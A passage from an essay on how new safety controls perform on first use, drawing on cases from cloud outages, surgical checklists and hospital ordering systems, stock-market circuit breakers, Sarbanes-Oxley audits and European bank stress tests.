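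Regular tests help, but they can miss some conditions. On 14 October 2026, staff at a Google data centre in the UK found problems during a quarterly test of the backup generators, so they disconnected one of the two main power lines for repairs. On 20 October a cable fault cut off the other line. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the controllers that start the generators detected voltage on the disconnected line and treated the site as if it still had power. There were two controllers in case one failed, but both ran the same logic. The generators never received the signal to start, the batteries ran out after a few minutes, and the disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

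The generator tests had evidently not covered a power cut during repairs. Google corrected the controllers' logic, ran full tests in which the generators took over the site's load, and told staff there to practise a revised emergency procedure twice per shift.

Rollbacks are a partial exception. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers dealt with 8.9 percent of incidents by rolling back a software release and 6.3 percent by rolling back a configuration change. It called rollback a widely used and efficient remedy. Engineers who frequently release software therefore get regular practice at undoing a release, but they may get much less practice at restoring deleted data. In Cloudflare's February outage, an engineer stopped the faulty task after 50 minutes, but repairing what it had deleted took more than four additional hours.

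Emergency controls are still worth including despite these risks. In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Lorin Hochstein argued that systems will always end up behaving unexpectedly, and that engineers can respond better if they have more ways to change a system while it runs. He called himself "a huge fan of killswitches". Google's red button shortened the company's June 2025 outage, although nobody had needed it before.

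### How often changes cause failures

Most software changes, including new controls, don't cause outages, and post-mortems leave out these uneventful changes. Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of a single system in one week of 2026.

Statistics on the causes of outages are easy to misread because they leave out changes that caused no problems. KL and colleagues cite industry reports that configuration and deployment changes trigger more cloud outages than anything else does. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) attributes most of the outages it examined to configuration errors. Estimating the risk of a change would require counting how many of all changes fail, and both findings cover only outages.

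The share of outages caused by changes can be very different from the share of changes that cause outages. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a year and has 20 outages, 15 of which are caused by a change. Changes then cause 75 percent of its outages, but only 0.15 percent of its changes cause one. A control with that record would be a poor example of something likely to fail on first use, though a failure could still do serious damage.

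Software controls can also drift, becoming less useful after their first run, as Meta's experience shows. Every code or configuration change at the company has to pass automatic health checks, which compare machines that have received the change with machines that have not. KL and colleagues report that these checks catch faults that earlier tests missed, because some faults appear only with real traffic and data. But the services change daily while their owners leave the checks alone, so a check that was well set at first can stop measuring what it was meant to. Engineers also learn to ignore checks that often raise false alarms.

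Even a complete count of changes would miss some failures if it covered only the period just after each release. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes a study by He and colleagues of 256 incidents in four large software systems. About 38 percent of the faulty changes had made a system less able to cope with later faults. Ordinary monitoring after a change misses this damage because the later fault may not occur for a long time.

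## Unpractised teams and ticked boxes in surgery

A computer carries out an untested step exactly as programmed, but people may carry it out slowly, forget part of it, or notice a problem and say nothing. Surgery offers some of the best evidence on how people handle a new procedure, because hospitals track their patients' outcomes and many have adopted the same procedure within a few years of one another.

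### Sixteen hospitals and a new heart operation

Surgeons normally split the breastbone to reach the heart and clamp the aorta, the body's main artery, from the outside. A technique introduced in the late 1990s let them work through a small cut between the ribs and block the aorta with a tiny balloon inflated inside it. *Framing for Learning* (Edmondson, 2003) describes how this changed the team's work. The surgeon can't see or feel the balloon, so the anaesthetist has to help guide it by ultrasound. The nurse and the technician who runs the heart-lung machine have to watch that the balloon stays in place and speak up if it moves.

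Adopting the operation poses the same problem as adopting a safety procedure, since skilled people have to do something unfamiliar together on a real patient. Every team had attended the same three-day course. The manufacturer expected teams to need about eight operations to become as fast as they were with conventional surgery, but most needed 30 to 40.

Early performance was also a poor guide to later performance. INFORMS's *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), a press release about a study of 660 of these patients, describes a team that was slower than average for its first seven operations. By the 50th, its estimated time was 132 minutes, compared with an average of 220.

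Edmondson, Richard Bohmer and Gary Pisano studied 16 hospitals to learn why some took to the technique and others gave it up. Psych Safety's *Disrupted Routines*, a summary of their 2001 paper, reports that they conducted 165 interviews over five months in 1998. They ranked the hospitals using data on all 669 operations from the hospitals' first six months with the technique. Size, resources, academic status and senior management's support did not explain the ranking.

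The team's behaviour explained success better. Staff felt able to speak up without being punished in all seven of the most successful hospitals, compared with two of the seven least successful. The surgeon actively coached the team in all seven successful hospitals and in one of the others. In six of the successful seven, team members remembered the surgeon telling them he needed to hear from them.

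If speaking up had nothing to do with success, a split as uneven as seven to two would occur by chance about once in 100 times. But Edmondson and her colleagues ran no statistical tests, because they considered the sample too small, and they called their ideas speculative. They used interviews to judge how safe staff felt, and people on a team that is doing well may find it easier to speak up. They also counted a hospital as successful if it used the technique often and increasingly, which does not show that it used the technique safely.

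### What the teams did before and after the first operation

Edmondson's later article compares four of the hospitals in detail, under invented names. The surgeon at "Chelsea" had already done 60 of the operations elsewhere and had advised the manufacturer on the design. He had no part in choosing the team. The rest of the team held a dry run without him, because he thought the technical side was simple and only the team needed training. Communication improved for the first four to six operations and then went back to normal. After almost 20 operations, he said the team didn't seem to be getting much better, and the hospital eventually abandoned the technique.

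At "Mountain", a newly arrived junior surgeon chose a team of people who had worked well together. The whole team, including him, held a dry run and talked through how they would have to communicate. They did six operations in the first week, compared with one or two at most hospitals. The team kept the same members for the first 15 operations, and the full team reviewed each one afterwards. They operated on similar patients for the first 30. Mountain became one of the manufacturer's most successful customers.

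The dry run does not by itself explain the difference, because a third hospital, "Janus", also held one without its surgeons and succeeded. Unlike Chelsea's surgeon, the one at Janus had asked the head of each profession to choose people for their skills, and he talked them through the operations. The fourth hospital, "Decorum", held no practice session and failed.

The evidence on keeping the same team is mixed too. Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano expected stable teams to help, but did not find this across the 16 hospitals. Decorum kept its trained team together and still gave up the technique. At another hospital, "Regional Heart Center", the surgeon scheduled the first operations without checking whether the trained staff were available. The first six were unexpectedly hard, and he said they "had to re-invent the wheel every time". He then brought the original team back, and the next 15 went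 much more smoothly. Some of the improvement would probably have come with practice anyway.

Edmondson reports that the Regional team kept its patients safe during those first six operations, though with considerable effort. A first use can therefore go badly for the staff without harming anyone. This outcome seems more likely when the staff are experts who know they are doing something difficult than when they think they are filling in a form.

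### The checklist's own first use

Atul Gawande, a surgeon in Boston, led the team that developed a surgical safety checklist with the World Health Organization. In his book *The Checklist Manifesto*, he recalls trying an early draft in his operating room. The nurse began ticking the boxes by herself. Gawande had meant the surgical team to talk through the items aloud, but the sheet had no instruction to do so. The draft was also too long, and some of its questions were unclear. The surgical team had given up on it by the end of the day.

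This first use failed visibly and did little harm. If the nurse had quietly finished the form, Gawande would have had a complete record of a check that nobody else in the room had taken part in.

The final version has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, discuss how much blood the patient might lose, and count the sponges and needles.

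Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. They recorded surgical results in one to four operating rooms at each hospital, introduced the checklist over one week to one month, and resumed recording during the first week of its use. Complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent of patients, and deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 percent.

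These results count against the hypothesis, because the improvement appeared within the first few months. But Haynes and colleagues reported averages for the whole period rather than weekly results, so the first operations could still have gone worse than the rest. Each hospital also had unusual help from a local project leader, its management, and the main investigators, who visited as part of the training.

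It is less clear how the checklist produced the improvement. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the first cut. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 percent, so more than four in ten still missed at least one. At one hospital the share hardly changed, from 94.1 to 94.2 percent, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better conversation within the team might explain this, but the researchers could not measure whether teams held their introductions and briefings.

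Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were part of a study. Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of a study team member in the operating room did not explain the fall in complications. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because staff knew about the project even when nobody was watching them.

### Ontario

Within weeks, the UK's National Health Service started a national programme based on the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every surgical hospital in the province when it had started using a checklist, and compared patients' results before and after.

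| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites | 101, covering almost all surgery in Ontario |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| When measurement resumed | First week of use | Three months after adoption |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither of Ontario's changes was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, but about five of the 101 hospitals would show a significant change by chance alone.

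Urbach and colleagues measured one three-month period that ended three months before each hospital adopted the checklist, and another that began three months after. They left out the three months just after adoption, although summaries of the study often say it covered them. The main results therefore don't show how the checklist performed in its first weeks, but the researchers found similar results when they tried longer and shorter intervals. The study is better evidence of what a procedure achieves once staff are used to it.

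Even a fall in the death rate as small as 0.71 to 0.65 percent would mean more than 60 deaths avoided among 106,370 operations in three months. The study was too small to show whether the fall was real. Its estimate of the change in the odds of death ranged from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. That range is hard to reconcile with deaths falling by almost half, as they did in the eight pilot hospitals, but it is compatible with a modest benefit.

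### Was the checklist used?

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes his view that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* gives his reasoning that complications fall when people carry out the checklist's steps. If a hospital requires a completed form, he argues, the person responsible will tick every box, and nobody can know the true compliance rate without watching.

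Ontario's compliance records can't rule this out. The hospitals reported 92 percent compliance from April to June 2010 and at least 98 percent afterwards, but a nurse in the same operating room often decided whether the team had completed the checklist. Ticking a box after the surgeon has started cutting is a clear example of completing the checklist only on paper.

Gawande, the checklist's developer, made a similar case in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He compared the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. He also cited a programme that trained surgical teams for a day at 74 US Veterans Administration hospitals, which had 18 percent fewer deaths than comparison hospitals. The Ontario result doesn't contradict that finding, because an 18 percent reduction falls just inside the range that Urbach and colleagues estimated.

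Leape and Gawande both argued that Ontario's results were measured too early. The measurements began only after three months, which weakens this objection. But according to Gawande, deaths in the Veterans Administration programme took three months to start falling and then fell in every quarter for a year. If Ontario had followed the same course, the study would have covered the start of the fall and missed most of it.

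Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals told the researchers that they had used a special intervention or educational programme, so the claim that they made little effort is also only partly right. Urbach and colleagues found that hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and so were presumably keener, did no better than those that waited. The date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm, but the result does not support the idea that reluctant late adopters had lowered the average.

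### Or was its effect small?

In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied to their critics that few people had considered the simplest explanation, that the checklist does less than its supporters believed. Earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, so no procedure should be able to halve them. North American hospitals had also been marking the operation site and monitoring patients' oxygen for years before these steps appeared on a checklist.

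The claim that a checklist failed because staff used it poorly is hard to test afterwards. If every success is credited to the checklist and every disappointing result is blamed on staff ignoring it, no result could count against the checklist. Observers in Ontario's operating rooms could have tested Leape's explanation at the time, but the study had none.

The hospitals' starting points might also explain the difference. AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a note on a US government agency's patient-safety website, pointed out that Ontario's complication rates before adoption were already as low as those in earlier studies after adoption. Ontario's death rate before adoption was 0.71 percent, below the pilot hospitals' 0.8 percent with the checklist. The comparison is rough because the patients were so different. About 61 percent of the Ontario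 operations were day cases and a fifth were on the eye, and few patients die after either.

A review of 25 studies, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, fits this explanation. Complications fell in places with few resources, but the checklist did not appear to be effective in developed countries. However, complications did fall at the four pilot hospitals in high-income countries, from 10.3 to 7.1 percent.

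If Leape was right, the remedy is to train staff and watch how they use the checklist, but if Urbach and colleagues were right, a hospital could train everyone perfectly and still see little change. Both could be partly right, because staff may have less reason to take a checklist seriously when it seldom catches anything.

### The patients who don't get the full checklist

A Dutch study by van Klei and colleagues (2012) seems at first to prove Leape right. Urbach and colleagues report that staff at the hospital fully completed the checklist for only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. Patients with a fully completed checklist had 77 percent lower odds of dying than patients before the hospital introduced it. The odds were slightly higher than before for patients with a partly completed checklist, though that difference could have been chance, and 57 percent higher for patients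 with none.

Patients who went without the checklist after its introduction died more often than patients had before, when nobody had it, so its absence can't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that staff skipped it for the sickest patients. Someone bleeding to death goes straight into surgery, and the team may reasonably decide not to spend two minutes on introductions. Such patients are more likely to die with or without the checklist. Their absence from the group with a full checklist makes that group look healthier than the average patient, and the checklist look more effective than it is.

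The finding still matters because, if staff skip the checklist mostly in emergencies, the overall completion rate overstates how well it protects the patients in most danger. A hospital could report 95 percent compliance even if most of its omissions were among the few patients for whom a missed allergy or a missing unit of blood would do the most harm.

### Recorded and observed use

Researchers who watch operations usually find that teams complete much less of the checklist than the records show. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, observed operations at a US children's hospital whose records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut. They saw no operation in which the team carried out every item. In a UK study that Leape cited, observers found 55 percent compliance with the checklist before surgery and only 9 percent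 with the part after it. By then the surgeon has finished, and some of the team may already be preparing for the next patient.

People tend to behave better when they are being observed, so the true gap between records and practice may be wider than these studies suggest.

Hospitals continue to rely on forms. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* examined 1,437 checklists from the University Hospital of Split, in Croatia, between April 2024 and May 2025. The forms were 78.3 percent complete at first. Completeness rose to 86.3 percent after a letter from the hospital's director, to 92.0 percent after meetings with heads of department and head nurses, and to 94.7 percent after managers reviewed an audit of the forms.

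Staff may have responded to the letter by carrying out more checks or by leaving fewer boxes empty, and the forms don't show which. Completion of the staff details section, which someone can fill in at any time, rose from 70.7 to 100 percent. Completion of the section for the end of the operation reached only 87.7 percent.

More than a decade after the first trial, the systematic review *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) found few studies describing how teams complete the checklist and how this relates to its effectiveness.

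There is better data of this kind for a related WHO checklist, used in childbirth. *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combined more than 6,000 observations of care with records of over 160,000 mothers and newborns in India, Indonesia and Pakistan. Birth attendants' adherence to recommended practices was 24 percentage points higher with the checklist. Deaths did not differ across the whole sample, but there were almost 10 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births where the checklist was observed in use.

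That is roughly what Leape would have predicted. It may also reflect the same bias as the Dutch figures, since a clinic with enough staff to use a checklist is likely to be safer in other ways. The 24-point improvement is easier to interpret, and it shows that staff can greatly change what they do without a measurable fall in overall deaths.

### Explaining why and showing how

Conley and colleagues (2011), in *Effective Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation*, interviewed surgeons and the people in charge of introducing the checklist at five hospitals in Washington State. They concluded that it worked best where leaders explained persuasively why staff should use it and showed them how. Where leaders did neither, staff became frustrated and lost interest, even if the hospital had ordered them to use it. A study of five hospitals can't establish how much this affects patients, but the findings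 fit what happened in Gawande's operating room, where the nurse had a form but didn't know it was supposed to start a conversation.

Higgins and Boorman, engineers at Boeing, reached a similar view from a wider range of industries. In *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Checklists*, they listed training, local champions, management support and freedom to adapt the wording among the factors behind successful use of the WHO checklist. They noted that practical confusion, such as over who should read out each section, can seem trivial but becomes important when a team is trying to use the checklist. A short rehearsal would reveal most such confusion.

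Practice does not stop people from ticking off items they haven't checked, and may even contribute to it. Higgins and Boorman describe research in which observers in airliner cockpits found that, during normal flights, crew members sometimes said an item was checked or set when it wasn't. Pilots have used checklists since the 1930s and run through them on every flight, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. Higgins and Boorman blame interruptions and complacency, among other things. A surgical team in its fifth year of using a checklist is less likely to be confused about an item than it was in its first week, but more likely to say "yes" before anyone has looked.

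### When a new safety system may have caused deaths

A checklist that nobody uses leaves patients about as safe as before, but a computer system that doctors must use to order drugs and tests could do more damage. The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced one in 2002. Such systems are meant to prevent mistakes caused by bad handwriting and wrong doses.

Han and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied children whom other hospitals had sent to Pittsburgh for specialist care. About 2.8 percent of them died in the 13 months before the hospital introduced the system, and about 6.6 percent in the five months after. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the children were.

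Han and colleagues suggested that the new system had delayed treatment. Doctors used to order drugs while a sick child was still on the way, but the computer would not accept an order until the child had arrived and staff had registered them. Entering an order also took longer than writing one, which kept doctors and nurses away from the bedside. At about the same time, the hospital had moved its drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy. It introduced the computer system throughout the building in six days, without enough order sets for intensive care. These are prepared groups of orders that a doctor can select together, instead of entering each one while a child is deteriorating.

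Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) looked for the same effect in the intensive care unit of a children's hospital in Seattle, which had installed the same company's software. They compared deaths in the 13 months before installation with deaths in the 13 months after and found no significant change. The hospital had prepared order sets for intensive care in advance, and the researchers attributed the result to careful design, introduction and support.

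Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that deaths at a children's hospital at Stanford fell by about a fifth after staff began using a computerised ordering system. They could not show that the system was the cause, because the hospital was also making other safety improvements. Stanford's staff also started using the system several years after Pittsburgh's and could learn from what had gone wrong there.

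The three hospitals prepared differently, which could plausibly explain their different results, but the studies also covered different patients. The Pittsburgh study covered children transferred from elsewhere, the Seattle study covered children in intensive care, and the Stanford study covered the whole hospital. All three compared one period with another, the same weak design as the early checklist studies, and nobody assigned hospitals at random to a fast or a careful introduction. Pittsburgh's figures cover only the first five months, when staff were least practised, while Stanford's average covers a year and a half and could hide a few bad weeks at the start.

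## Reactions to new controls in finance

A financial control can change the behaviour it is supposed to contain, unlike a surgical checklist, which has no effect on the disease. Investors, banks and auditors read the rules in advance and plan around them. The people in charge of the control may also have reasons to avoid one of its possible results. An engineer would not find either problem by checking every step of the procedure.

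### Four days of China's circuit breaker

A stock-market circuit breaker is a rule that stops all trading when prices move too far in a day, to give investors time to think. China adopted one after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, lost 45 percent in three months of 2015. According to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, the securities regulator invited comments in September, announced the rule on 4 December and put it into force on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5 percent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent.

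On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m., and trading halted for 15 minutes. Less than seven minutes after it resumed, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed. The regulator defended the circuit breaker rule, saying that China had no experience with such a mechanism and that the market needed time to adapt, according to MarketPulse's *Chinese Regulator Defends Use of Circuit Breaker*.

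On Thursday the index was down 5 percent at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. It was down 7 percent at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. By then, share prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT (2016).

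The mechanism itself worked, because trading stopped at the right levels on both days. A technical test would have found nothing wrong with it.

The second use also went worse than the first. The regulator had expected investors to get used to the rule, but they may have adapted by selling sooner, since Monday had shown them how quickly the second limit could follow the first. Two days are too few to establish this, but experience doesn't always make a control safer, because people can also learn to act before it takes effect.

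### The magnet effect

Economists call this rush to sell the magnet effect. As prices approach the limit, people sell to avoid being locked in, and their selling pushes prices to the limit. Jian and colleagues trace the idea to a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. In that model, investors who need to trade normally spread their orders over time, but trade sooner when a halt looks close.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that the effect can arise even if nobody panics. Their model has two investors, an optimist and a pessimist. While the market is open, the share price is the average of their valuations, weighted by their wealth. The optimist borrows money to buy extra shares, which is reasonable as long as he can sell some when bad news arrives. Once the market closes he can't sell, and further bad news could leave him unable to repay. He therefore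 has to sell the shares he bought with borrowed money by the time of the halt, and the pessimist will pay only what he thinks they are worth.

One of the paper's more surprising results is that a breaker can disturb prices more when pessimists own very little. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an optimist values a share at 100, a pessimist values it at 90, and the optimist has 90 percent of the wealth. The price is about 99 in an open market but falls to 90 when the breaker closes the market. If the two were equally wealthy, the price would fall only from about 95 to 90.

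The optimist anticipates the halt and starts to reduce his borrowing beforehand, which lowers the price. When the price is far from the limit that triggers a halt, the circuit breaker makes almost no difference to the chance of reaching it. Closer to the limit, the breaker makes the price more likely to reach it. This effect disappears when the price is so close that it is almost certain to reach the limit anyway.

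Chen and colleagues warned that designers who rely on price records from before a circuit breaker exists can badly underestimate how often it will stop trading, and so set the limit too tight. Anyone who tested the 5 and 7 percent limits on 2015 prices would have been studying investors who had no halt to fear, and more data from before the breaker would not have fixed this.

### How much the effect explains

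A spokesman for the Chinese regulator said that its circuit breaker "was not the main reason for the market slump" but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Analysts and investors said that the breaker's limits were too low and too close together.

Fang Xinghai, the regulator's vice chairman, later said the regulator had thought a standard practice in Western markets might also work in China, according to Shanghai Daily's *CSRC admits circuit breaker a mistake*. He pointed to the dominance of small investors in the Chinese market and to fear that the currency would lose value, which was adding to the pressure to sell. Jian and colleagues, by contrast, saw no major economic shock or news during those four days and considered the new rule the most important change from the relatively calm months before.

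To separate the effect of the circuit breaker from the general turmoil, researchers examined second-by-second trading in futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index. As the index fell towards a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, and more people wanted to trade at once without a matching increase in offers to trade with them. The chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility did not rise. In a comparison period with a large index move but no breaker, being close to the same levels had no significant effect on jumps. This supports a magnet effect, though a narrower one than the popular account of prices sliding ever faster towards the limit. The evidence comes from only two days of halts.

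The US evidence is mixed. In the published version of their paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the model on S&P 500 futures trading (the S&P 500 is an index of large US companies). The data ran from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Trading grew heavier as the market approached a limit, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. But the market gets close to a limit only after a steep fall, and steep falls tend to be volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

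In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, US prices fell to the first limit of 7 percent four times in ten days. The exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that just before those halts traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell. Exchanges have an interest in defending their rules, but the episode fits the complaint that China's limits were too close together. The next US limit, which prices never reached, was 13 percent, 6 percentage points below the first, compared with a gap of 2 points in China.

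The magnet effect therefore explains how fast prices fell after each halt better than it explains why they first fell 5 percent. On Thursday it may have contributed to both, since investors had already seen what happened after a first halt.

### The first American halt

The United States adopted its circuit breaker in October 1988, a year after a one-day crash of almost 23 percent, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger it until 27 October 1997. *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs that afternoon's trading.

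The breaker had a latent defect because its limits were set in points on the Dow Jones index, not percentages. The limits of 250 and 400 points equalled falls of about 12 and 19 percent in 1988, but only 4.5 and 7 percent by July 1996, because share prices had risen. A government working group had foreseen this and expected quarterly reviews of the limits. The exchanges eventually raised them to 350 and 550 points, but by October 1997 a fall of 350 points was only 4.54 percent. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

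The first halt began at 2:36 p.m. and lasted 30 minutes. Most trading firms told the SEC staff that they had no use for the halt and waited for it to end. Prices fell quickly after trading resumed and reached the second limit at 3:30, which closed the market half an hour early. The next day the Dow rose 4.71 percent.

Several firms reported that customers held back as the first limit approached because nobody had been through such a halt before. But some firms traded using computer models that did not account for halts, and they carried on as usual because they could not rewrite the models in an afternoon. These firms' unfamiliarity with the circuit breaker may have protected the market a little, much as attackers' unfamiliarity with new software can protect it.

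Almost every firm said that the second limit had a strong magnet effect. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01 percent a minute in the morning, 0.03 percent a minute before the first halt, and 0.10 percent a minute after it. But the fall did not speed up steadily, and it slowed just before the second limit. The SEC staff concluded that the limit may have had some effect, but that a single event couldn't settle the matter.

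| | United States, 27 October 1997 | China, 4 January 2016 | China, 7 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the rule took effect | Nine years | First trading day | Fourth trading day |
| Fall at the first limit | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Length of the first halt | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Trading time before the second limit | 24 minutes | About 6 minutes | About 1 minute |
| Fall at the second limit | 7.1% | 7% | 7% |

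From April 1998, the US exchanges used limits of 10, 20 and 30 percent and recalculated them in points every quarter. The limits China chose in 2016 were close to those the United States had given up. The American halts did little damage, and the SEC staff did not consider them a true test because the market was still orderly when they began. A rule can therefore have its first real use without being tested in the kind of emergency it was designed for.

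### The first year of internal-control audits

People who carry out a new control may react to it by doing too much. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 of the act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also send it. An outside auditor must then give an opinion on those controls. These requirements took effect in November 2004, and the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), wrote Auditing Standard No. 2 to govern the auditors' work.

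The regulator's review of the first year, PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005), found that some audits "were not as effective or efficient" as intended, as quoted in IAS Plus' *PCAOB report on audits of internal controls* (2005). For example, in a walkthrough, an auditor is supposed to follow a single transaction, such as a sale, from beginning to end. According to an extract in Compliance Week, some auditors used a different transaction to test each control, which takes longer and can miss a fault in the handover from one control to the next. Some auditors also repeated work by others that the standard allowed them to use.

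Much of this looks like an ordinary lack of practice. *PCAOB Cites Enormous Challenges of 404* (2005) reports that too few people had training or experience in testing controls, that there was too little time, and that companies that had neglected their controls for years had to repair them while the auditors were testing. The regulator expected audits to improve with experience.

*PCAOB Identifies Flaws in AS2 Use* (2007) reports that the regulator still found needless testing by auditors in the second year, despite their added experience, and that its chairman said auditors often read the standard as requiring them to be overly cautious. Auditors may also have had an incentive to be cautious, since they may be blamed for running too few tests if a weakness comes to light later, while the client pays for any extra ones. More practice does not remove that incentive, but clearer wording in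 the standard might.

Extra work did not always uncover the weaknesses in internal controls. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examines 56 companies that had to amend their first reports because they had missed serious weaknesses. The sample includes only known failures, so it can't show how common such failures were.

### Weaknesses that companies did not report

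Managers also had reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected errors in their published accounts caused by weak controls. Only a minority had admitted to the weaknesses while the accounts were still wrong. Companies that needed outside funding were less likely to admit to them.

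A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that announced corrections between 14 November 2004, when the duty took effect, and the end of 2010. Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015) reports that 134 of them, about 20 percent, had disclosed weaknesses beforehand. The period extends well beyond the first year, so the figure does not measure how often the controls failed on first use.

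The trend in the 2012 study is evidence against the hypothesis. If first use were the main problem, reporting should have improved as managers and auditors gained experience, but the share of companies that admitted their weaknesses fell over time. The companies that had to correct their accounts in later years may have differed from the earlier ones, which would weaken this evidence. Both studies also leave out companies that found a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error, so they make section 404 look less useful than it was.

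The penalties may help explain why some companies didn't disclose weaknesses. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the later study, penalties were more likely for companies that had disclosed weaknesses before correcting their accounts. Rice, Weber and Wu suggested that a manager who has reported a weakness can't later claim to have been unaware of it. Managers may have needed a few years to notice this pattern. If so, some of the later reports left out weaknesses because managers had learned that companies disclosing them were more likely to be penalized.

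### A stress test that Irish banks passed

In a bank stress test, regulators estimate how much a bank would lose in a bad economy and check whether its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) would be enough. On 23 July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS, 2010) published the results of its second EU-wide stress test. These included results for individual banks, which CEBS had not published after its first test in 2009.

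Seven of the 91 banks failed the EU-wide stress tests, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* reported that analysts had expected a shortfall of up to €90 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and their shares rose on the next trading day. By 29 November both were waiting for money from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

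Allied Irish Banks' (AIB's) pass depended on money it had not yet raised. To pass, a bank needed core capital, known as tier one, of at least 6 percent of its risk-adjusted assets after the test's hypothetical losses. The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests* put AIB's margin above that level at €352 million. But RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, explained that the result assumed AIB would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. On those figures, AIB would otherwise have missed the pass mark by about €7 billion, twice the combined shortfall of the seven banks that failed.

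The test also left out two dangers. It covered losses on loans and investments, but not a loss of funding. A bank can have enough capital on paper and still run out of cash if depositors and lenders withdraw their money. The test also applied the fall in government bond prices only to bonds that banks held for trading. Banks planned to keep most of their government bonds until repayment, and the test assumed no default on those. These gaps mattered most in a crisis when investors doubted governments and banks at the same time.

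The organisers had reason to avoid some results. The exercise was supposed to restore confidence, and announcing that a large bank had failed could have started the feared run on deposits. Assuming that a government would default would have been just as awkward for the governments involved. Seven banks did fail, but the analysts' estimates suggest that the test was too easy to pass. The organisers need not have acted in bad faith. Ireland's own regulator had set AIB's €7.4 billion target after a harsher test in March, so the bank's need for capital was already known.

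### The plan that nobody used for Credit Suisse

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed that large banks should have resolution plans. In a resolution, the authorities take control of a failing bank and impose losses on its owners and creditors, so that its essential services continue without a public rescue. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international group of central bankers, regulators and finance officials, set the standards for resolution.

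Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, failed in March 2023. FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) calls that year's failures "the first real test at a larger scale" of the new resolution system. Earlier uses of resolution on other banks had protected depositors and financial stability, but nobody had yet applied it to a bank of this size.

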